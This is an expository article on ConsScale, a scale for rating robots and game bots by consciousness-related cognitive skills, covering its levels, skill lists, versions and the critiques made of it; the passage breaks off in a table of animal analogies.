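# ConsScale: its levels, its cumulative score, and its use on game bots and robots

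## What ConsScale is and what it claims to measure

ConsScale is a scale for rating artificial agents, such as robots and computer-controlled video game players, by the cognitive skills that researchers associate with consciousness. Raúl Arrabales, Agapito Ledezma and Araceli Sanchis, computer scientists at Carlos III University of Madrid, developed it from about 2007 to 2011. A full rating consists of a level, a score from 0 to 1000 and a radar chart of the agent's strengths. There are thirteen levels, from −1 (Disembodied) to 11 (Super-Conscious), and an agent reaches a level only if it meets the requirements of that level and every level below. Some descriptions list twelve levels because they count level −1 separately, as a point of reference.

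*ConsScale. A Scale for Measuring Machine Consciousness* (Arrabales, 2007), published on Arrabales's website, describes the scale as a tool for assessing "the functional level of consciousness of a creature". The level is "functional" because Arrabales and his colleagues set out to rate what an agent can do, leaving aside whether it feels anything.

### Why researchers wanted a measure

Machine consciousness is the research programme that tries to build or model in machines the functions associated with consciousness. In the 2000s it was a young field whose members pursued quite different goals. In a review of the field, Gamez (2008) sorted the work into four areas:

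- machines with the outward behaviour that goes with consciousness;
- machines with the cognitive characteristics that go with it;
- machines whose architecture, on somebody's theory, causes or accompanies consciousness in humans;
- machines that have experiences of their own.

An engineer could work in any of the first three areas without believing that the machine felt anything. ConsScale belongs mainly to the second.

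Such variety made it hard to tell which systems were further along, since one group might build an attention mechanism and another a model of emotion, each based on its own theory. Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis (2009), in *Strategies for Measuring Machine Consciousness*, argued that a young field needs tools for comparison to measure its progress and identify promising lines of research. They also noted that many existing measures were valid only within the theory that had inspired them. They proposed finding the minimum on which the main theories agreed and building an interim measure on that. They thought a complete measure would have to wait for a complete theory of consciousness.

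Existing measures of consciousness did not suit machines. Doctors assess patients with behavioural scales such as the Glasgow Coma Scale, which was designed for humans. Neuroscientists look for characteristic brain activity, but most artificial agents have nothing that corresponds to a brain in enough detail. *Criteria for Consciousness in Artificial Intelligent Agents*, a 2008 workshop paper by Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis, gives the example of connections between the thalamus and the cortex. These may be a sign of consciousness in a mammal, but it makes little sense to look for them in a program, even one that simulates both structures. The paper adds that machines do not grow up in a human culture, so their behaviour follows other patterns, and that the machines of the time could not describe their own mental states as people can.

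Two other candidates, the Turing test and a set of axioms, came from computer science. A machine passes the Turing test if it converses well enough for a judge to take it for a human, so the test can't distinguish between systems below the human level. In 2003, Igor Aleksander and Barry Dunmall proposed axioms under which a conscious agent needs depiction (an inner representation of the world), imagination, attention, planning and emotion. In *ConsScale*, Arrabales Moreno, Ledezma Espino and Sanchis de Miguel (2008) took these criteria into account in their own scale but objected to the format, a single test for the presence of consciousness with no gradations.

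In their 2009 article, Arrabales and colleagues turned these complaints into six requirements. A suitable measure should apply to any system, whatever its hardware or technology, and to any problem domain. Available computers should be able to calculate it in a reasonable time. It should yield both a qualitative level and a number, and it should describe several dimensions, because a single total hides where a system is strong or weak. Finally, the evaluator should inspect the system's inner machinery as well as its behaviour, because a programmer can script behaviour that merely looks conscious. Arrabales and colleagues presented ConsScale as an attempt to supply graded, multidimensional tests, and they said that it gives no account of experience.

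Conscious Robots' *ConsScale Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, published on Arrabales's website, describes the levels as a possible roadmap for engineers as well as a measure. Engineers would build agents that can model other minds before attempting agents capable of full social life. The FAQ leaves open whether this is the best route.

### Experience and function

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or to be in pain. Functional consciousness is the cognitive work that accompanies consciousness, such as directing attention, planning, keeping a model of oneself and reporting one's thoughts. The distinction comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who used the term "access consciousness" for what the ConsScale papers came to call functional consciousness. By "access" he meant that a mental content is available for reasoning, speech and decision-making.

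In people, experience and function normally go together, but an injury can disturb them unevenly. Arrabales and colleagues discussed prosopagnosia, a disorder in which brain-damaged patients cannot consciously recognise faces but can recognise other things they see. These patients feel no familiarity when they see a close relative. Yet their brains still carry out some recognition covertly, and many can implicitly use what they know about the person. The case suggests that the word "consciousness" covers several capacities that can fail to different degrees, though it does not cleanly separate experience from function, since these patients lose part of both.

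The philosopher David Chalmers called explaining why there is any subjective experience at all the "hard problem", and explaining cognitive abilities such as attention the "easy problems". The latter are easy only by comparison, because scientists know roughly how to study them. According to the FAQ by Conscious Robots, ConsScale deals only with the easy problems, and its makers neither claim that a highly rated machine has experiences nor look for proof of them. Their journal article, *ConsScale* (2010), likewise leaves the probability of phenomenal states for discussion elsewhere. The project's home page, Conscious Robots' *ConsScale*, describes a scale for "measuring cognitive development in natural and artificial creatures", which is arguably the more accurate label. Level names such as Self-Conscious and Human-Like should also be read as descriptions of cognitive development. A robot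 at the Self-Conscious level has a model of itself and can use it in planning, but the rating leaves open whether the robot has subjective experience.

Arrabales and colleagues had at first tried to keep a closer link with experience. Their workshop paper of May 2008 introduced "Integrative Consciousness", by which they meant the functional side of phenomenal consciousness. Suppose a social robot recognises a face. Access makes the result available to the rest of the system, but the robot also needs to combine it with its context, so that it treats a known person as known. In humans, a feeling of familiarity does this. A machine could do it without any feeling, by using a familiarity flag, a simple marker in the data. Arrabales and colleagues held that Integrative Consciousness represents the useful function for which evolution selected experience in animals.

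That argument works only if experience has a function, which epiphenomenalists deny. They hold that brain processes produce both the behaviour and the feeling, and that the feeling itself causes nothing. Arrabales Moreno (2011) rejected epiphenomenalism in his doctoral thesis, *Evaluation and Development of Consciousness in Artificial Cognitive Systems*, but he listed the rejection among his working hypotheses and warned that these might turn out to be false. The second workshop paper, of August 2008, leaves out Integrative Consciousness and adopts what its authors call a purely functional approach.

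One objection to ConsScale is that it lists skills but leaves out experience, which many philosophers consider the whole puzzle of consciousness. Arrabales Moreno and colleagues anticipated this, granting that readers might find their proposal "reductionist and incomplete", but replied that it was still a valuable tool for assessing an agent "at least from a cognitive point of view". They thus accepted the objection and limited their claim to cognition. This seems the right response, although "consciousness" in the scale's name then means less than a casual reader would expect.

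In 2009, Arrabales and colleagues gave a fuller defence based on the order in which to do the research. They argued that consciousness in animals began with a body adapting to its surroundings, and that phenomenal states make little sense in a creature that lacks the cognitive abilities to go with them. On this view, engineers should solve the easy problems before trying to produce experience in a machine. They also followed Daniel Dennett in suggesting that the hard problem may look quite different once researchers have solved all the easy ones. They did not mean to discourage work on experience. They wrote that a measure covering both function and experience would be much more significant, on the hypothesis that the two will develop together in machines as they seem to have done in animals.

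If that hypothesis is right, and function and experience rise together in machines, a functional rating is also indirect evidence about experience. Otherwise, a machine could score 1000 and feel nothing. In their first workshop paper, Arrabales and colleagues had assumed that the two increase at the same rate across biological species, but for artificial agents they considered every combination possible in principle, including function without experience. ConsScale cannot test the hypothesis because it has no separate measurement of experience to check its ratings against. The advice to solve the easy problems first may still be good engineering, but inferring experience from a high rating requires a further argument, which Arrabales and colleagues did not claim to have.

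Arrabales Moreno studied experience separately from the scale, in another part of his thesis. He compared what a human reports on seeing certain stimuli with the explicit content that his software generates from the same stimuli. He hoped that a measure of progress on the easy problems of consciousness would help researchers characterise the hard one.

### The agent that the scale rates

Rating a wheeled robot and a video-game character on the same scale requires a description that fits both. The authors adapted an abstract model of an agent from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge and added a body to it. The table lists the model's parts with the authors' letters for them, and adds simple examples from a robot and from a game bot, a program that plays a video game.

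| Part | Role | In a wheeled robot | In a game bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body (B) | What the agent controls directly | Chassis and wheels | The bot's character |
| Environment (E) | Everything outside the body | Rooms and obstacles | The game map and other players |
| Sensors (S) | Bring in information | Sonar and contact panels | Sight of other players, damage to the character |
| Effectors (A) | Carry out actions | Motors | Commands to run, turn and fire |
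| Sensorimotor coordination (R) | Works out the next action | Control program | Control program |
| Memory (M) | Stores what the agent has perceived or worked out | A map of explored rooms | An enemy's last known position |

These parts form a loop. The sensors provide information about the environment (exteroceptive sensing) and the agent's own body (proprioceptive sensing). The coordination machinery computes an action from this information and the agent's internal state, the effectors carry it out, and the sensors then register what has changed. In the simplest case, the action is a fixed function of the sensor readings, A = R(S). An agent with a working memory can respond differently to the same readings at different times, because its action also depends on the memory, A = R(S, M). Even an agent that stores nothing has a minimal internal state in the authors' sense, namely the rules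 its programmer built in.

The coordination machinery matters most because Arrabales Moreno and colleagues define consciousness, in computational terms, as a single serial thread that brings together information from several senses at once and coordinates voluntary action. They expect it to emerge from the interaction of many specialised processes rather than from any one component, and R and M may be spread across the whole system. Agents at higher levels need further parts, and the glossary in Conscious Robots' *level tables* includes an attention mechanism, a way to assess the agent's own status, and representations of the self and of other selves.

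In this model, a body can be non-physical as long as there is a boundary between what an agent controls directly and what it can affect only by acting on it. A game bot, for example, moves its own character directly but can influence an opponent only through what that character does. The environment may also be simulated. Conscious Robots extends the scale to web agents, which are programs that operate on the internet, and treats sending a message as equivalent to a physical action when an evaluator analyses behaviour. Software does not count as an agent if its boundary with its surroundings cannot be identified, or if it has no working connection between what it senses and what it does.

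This definition is broad. Arrabales and colleagues wrote that an active body is essential for acquiring consciousness, but once a message counts as an action, "body" means little more than a boundary with inputs and outputs. The definition rests on a view that Arrabales Moreno set out in his thesis, that consciousness is a process, like running software, and that any physical medium that can perform the right computation can produce it. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose disagree, and attribute conscious experience to quantum effects inside neurons. If they are right, an agent running on an ordinary computer cannot have experiences, however well its program is organised, but its ConsScale rating would not change, because the rating concerns only what the agent can do.

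### Versions

The authors first presented the scale in Estoril, Portugal, on 12 May 2008, then in a second workshop paper, *ConsScale* (2008), in Helsinki on 21–22 August. Both papers describe the levels by their architecture and typical behaviour, without a score. (Arrabales's web post is dated 27 September 2007, but it mentions the score and an online calculator, so he must have revised it later.) Version 2 followed at a conference in Hong Kong in June 2009, with a numbered list of cognitive skills and a formula for the score. The article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* appeared in March 2010 and the thesis in February 2011. The project's website later offered version 3 calculators, one for agents in general and one for bots in first-person shooter games. From here on, the skills and scores are those of version 2 unless another version is named, because the authors published its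 skill list and formula in full.

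## The thirteen levels and what each requires

ConsScale defines each level by the architectural components an agent has, such as a memory or an attention mechanism, and by its cognitive skills. Each skill has a label of the form CS i,j, so CS 4,6 is the sixth skill of level 4. Arrabales Moreno drew the skills from four functions that he considers characteristic of a conscious agent: learning, the regulation of behaviour by emotion, theory of mind (the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others), and executive function (the control an agent needs to keep to a goal despite distractions). Each function becomes more elaborate at higher levels. Learning, for example, begins with trial and error and goes on to learning from rewards, drawing general lessons, using tools and learning social strategies.

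An agent can have an architectural component without the skills that should come with it. *ConsScale Generic Calculator* (Arrabales, 2016), an online rating tool, shows the level of an agent's architecture next to its overall ConsScale level.

### Levels −1, 0 and 1: nothing to test

The three lowest levels describe things that do not qualify as agents. A thing at level −1 (Disembodied) has no boundary separating it from its surroundings, so it has no body in ConsScale's sense. Conscious Robots' *ConsScale Levels of Consciousness* compares it to an amino acid inside a protein. Level 0 (Isolated) adds a body with a clear boundary but no sensors, effectors or processing, and the body affects its surroundings only by being in the way. Level 1 (Decontrolled) adds sensors and effectors that either do not work or are not connected to each other. A robot with a working camera and running motors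 would be at level 1 if the camera image never influenced the motors.

These levels have no cognitive skills because a skill shows in how an agent responds to what it senses, and agents at these levels have no link between sensing and action. Arrabales Moreno and colleagues therefore assign the three levels by inspecting the architecture alone, checking for a boundary, for sensors and effectors, and for a working connection between them. The three levels are exempt from the cumulative rule, which makes sense because an agent that responds to its surroundings cannot also be an inert body.

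These levels are of little practical use to evaluators. Arrabales Moreno writes in his thesis that level −1 is not used to rate real systems and that level 1 agents are rare. The levels are included mainly to show that a body and a working exchange with the environment come before any cognition.

### The 44 skills

Skills begin at level 2. The table paraphrases the version 2 list published by Conscious Robots and keeps its order, so CS 6,3 is the third item at level 6. The components for each level come from Arrabales Moreno's thesis.

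| Level | Component added | Number of skills | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Reactive | Sensorimotor coordination | 1 | Fixed reflexes |
| 3 Adaptive | Memory, and sensors for the agent's own body | 2 | Learning new reflexes; using the sense of its own body to adapt responses |
| 4 Attentional | Attention mechanism | 10 | Selecting relevant sensory information; selecting relevant motor information; selecting relevant memories; judging selected things good or bad; choosing what to store; learning by trial and error; following or escaping from a target; judging its success at one goal; planning the next few actions; depicting what it perceives |
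| 5 Executive | Memory for several contexts | 5 | Switching between tasks; pursuing several goals; judging its success at several goals; learning from rewards; planning for all active goals |
| 6 Emotional | Assessment of the agent's own state | 5 | Background emotions; effects of these emotions on the body; feelings, which represent those effects; an up-to-date map of the body; generalising from lessons |
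| 7 Self-Conscious | Model of the self | 7 | Relating the self to perception; relating it to action; relating it to feelings; recognising itself; planning with itself as an actor; using imagined states in plans; learning to use tools |
| 8 Empathic | Models of other selves | 5 | Modelling others as subjects; learning by imitation; collaborating on a common goal; making plans that take others into account; making new tools |
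| 9 Social | Accurate report | 4 | Lying and cunning; learning new strategies of that kind; reporting mental content accurately; developing a culture (groups) |
| 10 Human-Like | Accurate verbal report | 4 | Accurate verbal report and advanced language; passing the Turing test; adapting the environment to its needs; developing a civilisation and advancing technology (groups) |
| 11 Super-Conscious | Coordination of several streams of consciousness | 1 | Managing several streams of consciousness |

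### Levels 2 and 3: reflexes and learning

A level 2 agent typically acts by reflex. For example, a robot might back away in the same way every time its bumper touches something. The agent has no explicit memory and cannot learn, although a population of such agents could adapt over generations if they reproduced and mutated. Agents from this level up are called "situated" because the loop between sensing and action is closed.

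Level 3 adds a memory, so a robot that has repeatedly hit a glass door could learn to slow down as it approaches. A robot at this level also needs sensors for its own body, so that its internal state can inform its choice of actions. The typical behaviour is orientation and positioning. Arrabales Moreno and colleagues say that sensing its own body does not make a robot self-aware.

In the first workshop paper, of May 2008, Arrabales and colleagues called level 3 Rational and placed most belief-desire-intention agents there. These are programs that choose actions by consulting stored beliefs, desires and intentions. By August they had renamed the level Adaptive, and version 2 required agents to learn new reflexes (CS 3,1). A belief-desire-intention agent with a fixed library of plans would have reached level 3 under the May definition but would fail this later requirement.

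### Level 4: attention and evaluation

A level 4 agent in ConsScale has an attention mechanism that selects some of the contents available from its sensors and memory, and directs perception and action towards them. The agent also senses things that it does not process explicitly.

The agent then evaluates the object it has selected in light of its goals. If the evaluation is positive, it approaches the object or forms a bond with it; if negative, it moves away and strengthens the boundary between itself and the object. The typical behaviours of this level are therefore attack and escape. In ConsScale, this kind of evaluation is considered a primitive emotion.

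Suppose a security robot patrols a warehouse. It picks out a moving figure from everything in view, recalls that such a figure once damaged it, evaluates the figure negatively and retreats. If the figure turns out to be harmless, the robot can revise its evaluation, which is what trial-and-error learning means in ConsScale. Evaluation also affects memory, since the robot is more likely to store an encounter that mattered to its goals. Level 3 reflex learning continues alongside these processes.

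The tenth skill, depiction, comes from the axioms of Aleksander and Dunmall. Arrabales Moreno describes it in his thesis as representing where perceived objects are relative to one another. The robot would need to represent, for example, that the figure is standing to the left of the door.

Level 4 contains nearly a quarter of the skills in version 2, and its name describes only some of them. An agent could have an excellent attention mechanism and still fail to reach the level because it cannot plan a few actions ahead or judge its own success. The step from level 3 to level 4 is therefore much larger than the step from 2 to 3, at least in the number of skills an engineer has to build.

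### Level 5: several goals at once

A level 4 agent needs to judge its success at only one goal. Level 5 adds a memory that can hold several working contexts, so the agent can suspend a task, turn to another and later resume the first where it left off. Psychologists call this ability set shifting. The warehouse robot could interrupt its patrol to recharge and then continue from the same aisle.

At this level, several goals compete for the agent's time, so it needs a way to set priorities. It evaluates its own actions as well as objects and events, and learns from the results. ConsScale's term for this is emotional learning or reinforcement learning. Typically, the agent gives more time and effort to the tasks it finds more rewarding. Its planning has to take all active goals into account, so the robot might choose a patrol route that passes the charging station.

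However, the agent applies what it learns only to the task. If it discovers that one corridor is slippery, it changes how it patrols that corridor but draws no wider conclusion.

### Levels 6 to 9: from "I know" to "I know you know I know"

The next four levels follow the developmental psychologist Michael Lewis, who in 2003 described four stages in a child's growing awareness:

- "I know";
- "I know I know";
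- "I know you know";
- "I know you know I know".

The ConsScale papers assign four stages in the acquisition of theory of mind to levels 6 through 9. For example, a girl might first know where a toy is hidden and act on that knowledge (level 6). She then becomes aware that she knows (level 7), understands that her brother knows too (level 8), and finally understands that he knows she knows (level 9).

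**Level 6, Emotional.** The agent gains a mechanism for assessing its own state. ConsScale's account of feelings comes from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who held that an emotion changes the organism and a feeling is the organism's representation of that change. The agent first forms a "background emotion", a general evaluation of how it is doing rather than of any single object. This evaluation affects its body, and the agent represents those effects. For example, a robot that has failed at several tasks in a row might form a negative general evaluation, which causes it to move more slowly. It has a feeling in ConsScale's sense once it represents this slowing as an effect of its own condition.

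They hold that a sense of "I know" arises from this mapping, which is a rather unusual reading of Lewis's first stage. Storing a fact cannot be enough for it, since an agent with a memory can do that at level 3. Level 6 adds the ability to relate events to the agent's own condition. Arrabales Moreno and colleagues call this the first level at which an agent is to some extent conscious, though not yet self-conscious. Three months earlier they had described it as conscious "in the sense of self-awareness", so they seem to have been unsure where self-awareness begins.

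Level 6 also includes two other skills, an accurate map of the body and generalisation. To illustrate the first, Arrabales Moreno describes a humanoid robot that touches things with its hand. When it touches its own body, contact sensors in the touched area respond at the same moment, but when it touches a foreign object they do not. The robot can use this difference to work out what belongs to its body. To illustrate generalisation, he imagines a loading robot that has become afraid of handling loads of more than 500 kilograms. A level 6 robot would avoid such loads in new tasks too, because it has learned something about itself as well as about one job.

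**Level 7, Self-Conscious.** A level 7 agent has an explicit model of itself, including a symbol that stands for the agent. At level 6, information about the agent's own state already feeds into its decisions, but the self is implicit because no separate symbol stands for it. The explicit model lets the agent have what the philosopher David Rosenthal calls higher-order thoughts, or thoughts about thoughts ("I know I know"), and in particular thoughts about itself.

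An agent with an explicit self can include itself as an actor in its plans, simulate the likely results of its actions before it performs them, and afterwards judge whether the plan served it well. A tall robot could foresee getting stuck under a low beam and take another route, without hitting the beam first. ConsScale lists tool use as a typical behaviour of this level, on the view that an agent must see itself as an actor in the plan to learn how to use a tool.

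Their reference test is the mirror test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced for primates. Usually, an experimenter marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror. If the animal then touches the mark on its own body, it has apparently recognised itself. Researchers have adapted the test to other mammals and to machines, and Arrabales and colleagues cite an experiment that Junichi Takeno's group designed to test whether a small robot recognises its reflection.

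Passing the mirror test would be evidence for self-recognition (CS 7,4), one of seven skills at this level. It would be much weaker evidence for the other six, since a program might pass by checking whether the movements in the mirror match its own motor commands. Arrabales and colleagues did not treat the test as sufficient, because the agent must also meet the requirements of every lower level.

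**Level 8, Empathic.** The agent now applies its model of a self to others, treating them as subjects with their own knowledge and intentions ("I know you know"). Collaboration is the typical behaviour. Two robots carrying a table down a staircase, for example, do better if each can anticipate what the other has noticed and is trying to do. "Empathic" refers to this modelling of other minds, and the skill list does not require concern for their welfare.

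The level also includes making new tools. In 2008, Arrabales Moreno and colleagues wrote that learning to use tools requires both a body map and the ability to see others as selves. But tool use belongs to level 7, and seeing others as selves comes only at level 8. Taken literally, this means no agent could climb the scale in order. The thesis removes the conflict by requiring a model of others only for learning tool use *by imitation*. An agent can then learn to use a tool on its own at level 7 and by watching somebody else at level 8.

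**Level 9, Social.** At Lewis's last stage, agent A understands that agent B may have beliefs about A's own beliefs, desires and intentions. The typical behaviour is what Arrabales and colleagues call Machiavellian strategy, which includes lying, cunning and leadership. To lie about where a parcel is, A must understand that B forms beliefs about what A knows and will take A's statement as a sign of it. Arrabales and colleagues say this is the first level at which an agent can lie on purpose. They suggest that existing mathematical models of Machiavellian intelligence might help evaluators test for it.

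The new component, accurate report, lets the agent communicate its internal state. Honest report and deliberate deception therefore appear at the same level, which is reasonable because both require the agent to know its own mental state and how the listener will interpret it.

### Levels 10 and 11: the human level and beyond

Level 10 represents a healthy adult human. The agent can describe its mental states in words, use complex external tools for learning, extend its knowledge through media such as writing, and profoundly change its environment. In 2008, Arrabales Moreno and colleagues gave levels 9 and 10 the same architecture and attributed the difference to culture, which affects how an individual uses its brain. The thesis separates them by adding a component for accurate verbal report.

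In ConsScale, the Turing test is considered the obvious test for this level, and passing it is also listed as a skill, CS 10,2. This entry is odd because it is itself a test, while the other skills are abilities that would each need a test. Conscious Robots adds that even the Turing test covers only one domain, human verbal interaction. Passing it would not show, for instance, that an agent can adapt its environment to its needs.

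A level 11 agent runs several streams of consciousness within one self and one body. It needs a mechanism to coordinate them and allocate physical resources, since two streams cannot move the same arm in different directions at the same time. Arrabales Moreno's example is an agent that holds several conscious conversations at once over different lines and can use what it learns in one almost immediately in the others.

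Arrabales and colleagues admitted that they could not envisage a conclusive behavioural test for this level, because they knew of no existing example. An ordinary program, for instance, can conduct many conversations in parallel and share data between them, and an observer could not tell from the conversations alone whether each was a separate stream of consciousness. The level is also hard to reconcile with their computational definition of consciousness as a single serial thread. If one thread makes an agent conscious, several threads might equally well be several conscious agents that share a body. The requirement of a common self-model is meant to exclude this, but they do not explain how an evaluator would establish that the threads share one self.

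### Where the definitions are vague

Some skills overlap. CS 9,3 is the accurate report of mental content and CS 10,1 is accurate *verbal* report, so they should differ in whether the agent uses language, but the general descriptions already give level 9 agents linguistic capabilities. The project's own raters confused the two skills. Conscious Robots credits ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot, with CS 9,3 and describes that skill as "accurate verbal report". ELIZA picks out keywords in what the user types and uses a script to build well-formed replies. It has no evident mental content to report, so the credit for CS 9,3 is doubtful even on a generous reading.

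The learning skills are also hard to separate. An agent learns new reflexes at level 3, learns by trial and error at level 4 and learns from rewards at level 5. Reinforcement learning is a form of trial and error, and a programmer could use one such algorithm for all three. The evaluator would then have to decide whether to credit the agent with one skill or several. The evaluator could sensibly decide by what the agent learns about (a reflex, an object or its own actions), but the short definitions don't specify this.

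CS 9,4 and CS 10,4 pose a different problem because they concern groups. No single robot can develop a culture, just as no single human has ever developed a civilisation. Taken literally, the wording would require an engineer to build a whole population and wait before any member could reach level 9. It is also inconsistent with level 2, where a population of agents may adapt over generations but ConsScale excludes this because it rates individuals. At levels 9 and 10, it counts what a population achieves. The thesis has a milder version of level 10, in which agents may form a complex culture or take part in human culture. An evaluator could test an individual for the second ability, and the scale would be more usable if both skills were worded that way.

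The meaning of "emotion" in ConsScale changes with the level. At level 4, it means that the agent evaluates an object as good or bad, which a program could store as a positive or negative number. A reader who takes the word in its everyday sense will therefore credit a level 4 robot with far more than its skills require. At level 5 the word covers the agent's judgement of its own progress, and at level 6 it covers the agent's general condition. The sources are inconsistent about where self-assessment begins. Arrabales Moreno and colleagues wrote in August 2008 that it was already present at level 4, while the thesis describes it as part of level 5 but adds the corresponding component only at level 6.

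Many definitions also lack a threshold. CS 4,9 requires an agent to calculate its next *n* actions but sets no minimum for *n*. "Relevant", "advanced" and "accurate" are matters of degree, but the evaluator has to mark each skill as present or absent. A beaver that builds a dam adapts its environment to its needs, which meets the literal wording of CS 10,3, a skill at the level of adult humans.

Some of this looseness is deliberate, because the authors wanted definitions that fit any agent and expected evaluators to supply exact tests for each domain. Conscious Robots recommends that, where possible, tests for higher skills also call on the lower ones, so that an agent cannot pass with an isolated trick. This is good advice, but it leaves so much to whoever designs the tests that two evaluators could apply the same list to the same robot and disagree about its level without either making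 a mistake.

### What version 3 changed

The 2011 thesis contains the 48 skills of version 3. Levels 2 to 11 have 1, 7, 5, 6, 6, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 1 skills, respectively. Arrabales Moreno moved six skills and added four.

Version 3 moves five skills from level 4 to level 3. These are selecting sensory information, selecting motor information, selecting remembered information, evaluating what has been selected, and choosing what to store. An agent now needs eight skills in all to reach level 3, up from three in version 2, but it still needs thirteen to reach level 4. A robot that learns new reflexes and senses its own body, but selects nothing, would drop from level 3 to level 2, while a robot at level 4 would stay there.

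The accompanying descriptions do not fully match the revised skill list. The thesis still presents attention and evaluation as new at level 4, and it adds the attention mechanism there, although the list now requires selection at level 3. The sixth move shifted the ability to adapt the environment from level 10 to level 9. Arrabales Moreno still describes level 10 agents as able to change their environment to an extreme degree, so he presumably saw a difference of degree between the two levels.

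The four new skills are about the agent's inner contents:

- CS 5,6: forming distinct percepts that combine several senses and have a meaning based on the agent's dealings with its environment;
- CS 6,6: representing a stream of such percepts that includes the agent's own state;
- CS 7,8: representing its explicit mental content and communicating it to itself, as a continuous flow of inner images;
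- CS 8,6: enriching these images with models of others and of its relation to them.

Together, the new skills describe the gradual growth of an inner life, or at least of its functional counterpart. They resemble a criterion of the engineer Pentti Haikonen, who held that a conscious system must be able to report its mental content to itself and to others, for example in inner speech. Arrabales Moreno and colleagues said in 2008 that they took this criterion into account, and version 3 incorporates it more explicitly. The new skills are among the hardest to test. An evaluator can see a robot use a tool, but would have to inspect and interpret its internal data to decide whether it has a continuous flow of inner images.

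The revision also formalized how the skills depend on one another. *The Cognitive Development of Machine Consciousness Implementations*, an article on the revised scale, treats them as a partially ordered set, in which some pairs of skills have a fixed order and others have none. In the thesis, Arrabales Moreno writes CS 6,4 < CS 7,4 to express that self-recognition requires an up-to-date map of the body. Dependencies are transitive, so self-recognition also requires whatever the body map requires. No skill may depend on another at the same level or a higher one.

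The last condition may explain the moves from level 4 to level 3. In ConsScale, trial-and-error learning means evaluating something again, so it depends on a first evaluation, and version 2 had both at the same level. But similar dependencies remain within other levels, so the list does not fully match the formal account. Planning for all active goals (CS 5,5) seems to require the pursuit of several goals (CS 5,2), and a feeling (CS 6,3) represents the bodily effect of an emotion (CS 6,2).

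Lewis's stages form one chain within this order. It starts with all six skills of level 6, followed by CS 7,1 to 7,5, then CS 8,1 to 8,4, then CS 9,1 and 9,2. The chain leaves out imagination and tool use, the sixth and seventh skills of level 7. On this account, an agent could learn to model other minds without having used a tool, but under the cumulative rule it could not reach level 8.

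## Animals, children and the argument for a fixed order

The cumulative rule is stricter than the dependencies between skills require. Self-recognition may depend on a map of the body, but an agent at level 7 needs every skill from levels 2 to 6, including any that self-recognition does not depend on. Arrabales Moreno illustrates the rule with two agents. Agent A meets the requirements of levels 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 but lacks something at level 4, so its nominal level (its level under the cumulative rule) is 3. Agent B meets the requirements of levels 2, 3 and 4 and has no higher skills, so its nominal level is 4. On the version 2 list, agent B could rank higher with only 13 skills to agent A's 29.

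*ConsScale Frequently Asked Questions* describes a bot for the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004 that is a level 3 agent even though it has six of the ten skills at level 4 and two of the five at level 5.

The rule has also become harder to satisfy. In 2008, Arrabales Moreno and colleagues applied it to the characteristic behaviour of each level, so an agent needed to show about one pattern of behaviour per level. Version 2 divided the levels into 44 skills, and missing any one of them could keep an agent at a lower level.

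### The case for a single path

Arrabales Moreno and colleagues based the order of the levels on the evolution of species and the growth of a child, the only processes known to have led to adult human consciousness. In their second workshop paper, they wrote that it is easy to observe consciousness increasing during both. They tried to pick out the most significant stages, and called human evolution "the most advanced example we know of building a conscious agent". An engineer with only one working example may well do best to build in the same order.

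They also argue, more specifically, that doing generally comes before understanding. They cite Haikonen's view that an agent has to explore before it can make sense of what it perceives, so they put exploratory action low on the scale and imagination higher up. A robot that has pushed boxes can draw on that experience when it imagines pushing one. They follow the psychologist William James in holding that the body and its actions come before cognition. Their example is that people learn to speak before they learn grammar. They also take from Damasio the idea that a feeling represents a change in the body, so the change has to come first.

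These reasons differ in strength. If a feeling is by definition a representation of a bodily change, no agent, including a machine, can have the feeling without some bodily change to represent. The grammar example only describes how people usually learn. A programmer can give a machine a complete grammar before it has produced a sentence.

Arrabales Moreno and colleagues also argued that higher skills are useless without the lower ones. They regard consciousness as one "integrated grand function" that an agent has to a greater or lesser degree, and say imagination contributes nothing to a conscious agent that cannot adapt or explore. The thesis similarly states that it is better for an agent to perceive, adapt and pay attention than to switch between tasks and plan without those abilities, if an agent of the second kind is possible at all.

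The authors mean useless for building a *conscious* agent. The claim would be false about usefulness in general, since a traditional chess program plans many moves ahead without learning any reflexes or sensing a body, and it is very useful for playing chess. But the authors think of a conscious agent as one that integrates all these skills, so their narrower claim is true almost by definition and gives little independent support to the order.

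They anticipated the main objection. The scale follows one line through what they called the "virtually infinite map of possible artificial agent implementations", and a critic could ask why some function does not belong at a different level. They answered briefly that the scale is inspired by biology. For the same reason, they refused to define "hybrid" levels for agents whose machinery and behaviour fall outside the line that led to human consciousness.

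This explains why Arrabales and colleagues chose the line, but it does not show that other lines fail. It also fits poorly with their first workshop paper, in which they argued that any machine consciousness would differ in nature from human consciousness. If so, the human path may be a poor guide to machine consciousness.

The thesis is more cautious. Arrabales Moreno concedes that nobody has rigorously demonstrated the evolutionary account of consciousness, though he considers it undeniable that cognitive abilities form a hierarchy associated with evolution. He accepts that the skills could be distributed differently over the levels, and that the scale would be inaccurate for a kind of consciousness radically unlike ours. He defends the scale as valid at least for projects that try to imitate mechanisms of the human brain, which he says most machine consciousness projects do. This is reasonable,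 but it gives up the earlier aim of measuring any system.

The order differs even among the authors' own lists. The 2008 paper puts planning after feelings in its list of the functions that an agent gains step by step, but version 2 has basic planning at level 4 and feelings at level 6. In the thesis, one sequence puts planning after the ability to switch between tasks, while the skill list puts basic planning a level before it. The sequences may refer to more advanced planning, but such discrepancies still suggest that the authors had to make choices that biology did not determine.

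Another difficulty is the advice to design tests of higher skills so that they also require the lower ones. In the thesis, Arrabales Moreno adds that an agent without the lower skills fails such a test and gets no credit for the higher skill. Evaluators who follow this advice will therefore rarely find an agent that has a higher skill but lacks a lower one, even if such agents are common. Their results are then not evidence for the order, because the evaluators built the order into the tests.

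### Where the authors placed animals and children

The table gives the biological analogies and human ages that Conscious Robots lists for each level. Both 2008 papers and the thesis give the same ones.

| Level | Biological analogy | Human age |
|---|---|---|
| −1 Disembodied | Amino acid in a protein | None |
| 0 Isolated | Isolated chromosome | None |
| 1 Decontrolled | Dead bacteria | None |
| 2 Reactive | Virus | None |
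| 3 Adaptive | Earthworm | 1 month |
| 4 Attentional | Fish | 5 months |
| 5 Executive | Quadruped mammal | 9 months |
| 6 Emotional | Monkey | 1 year |
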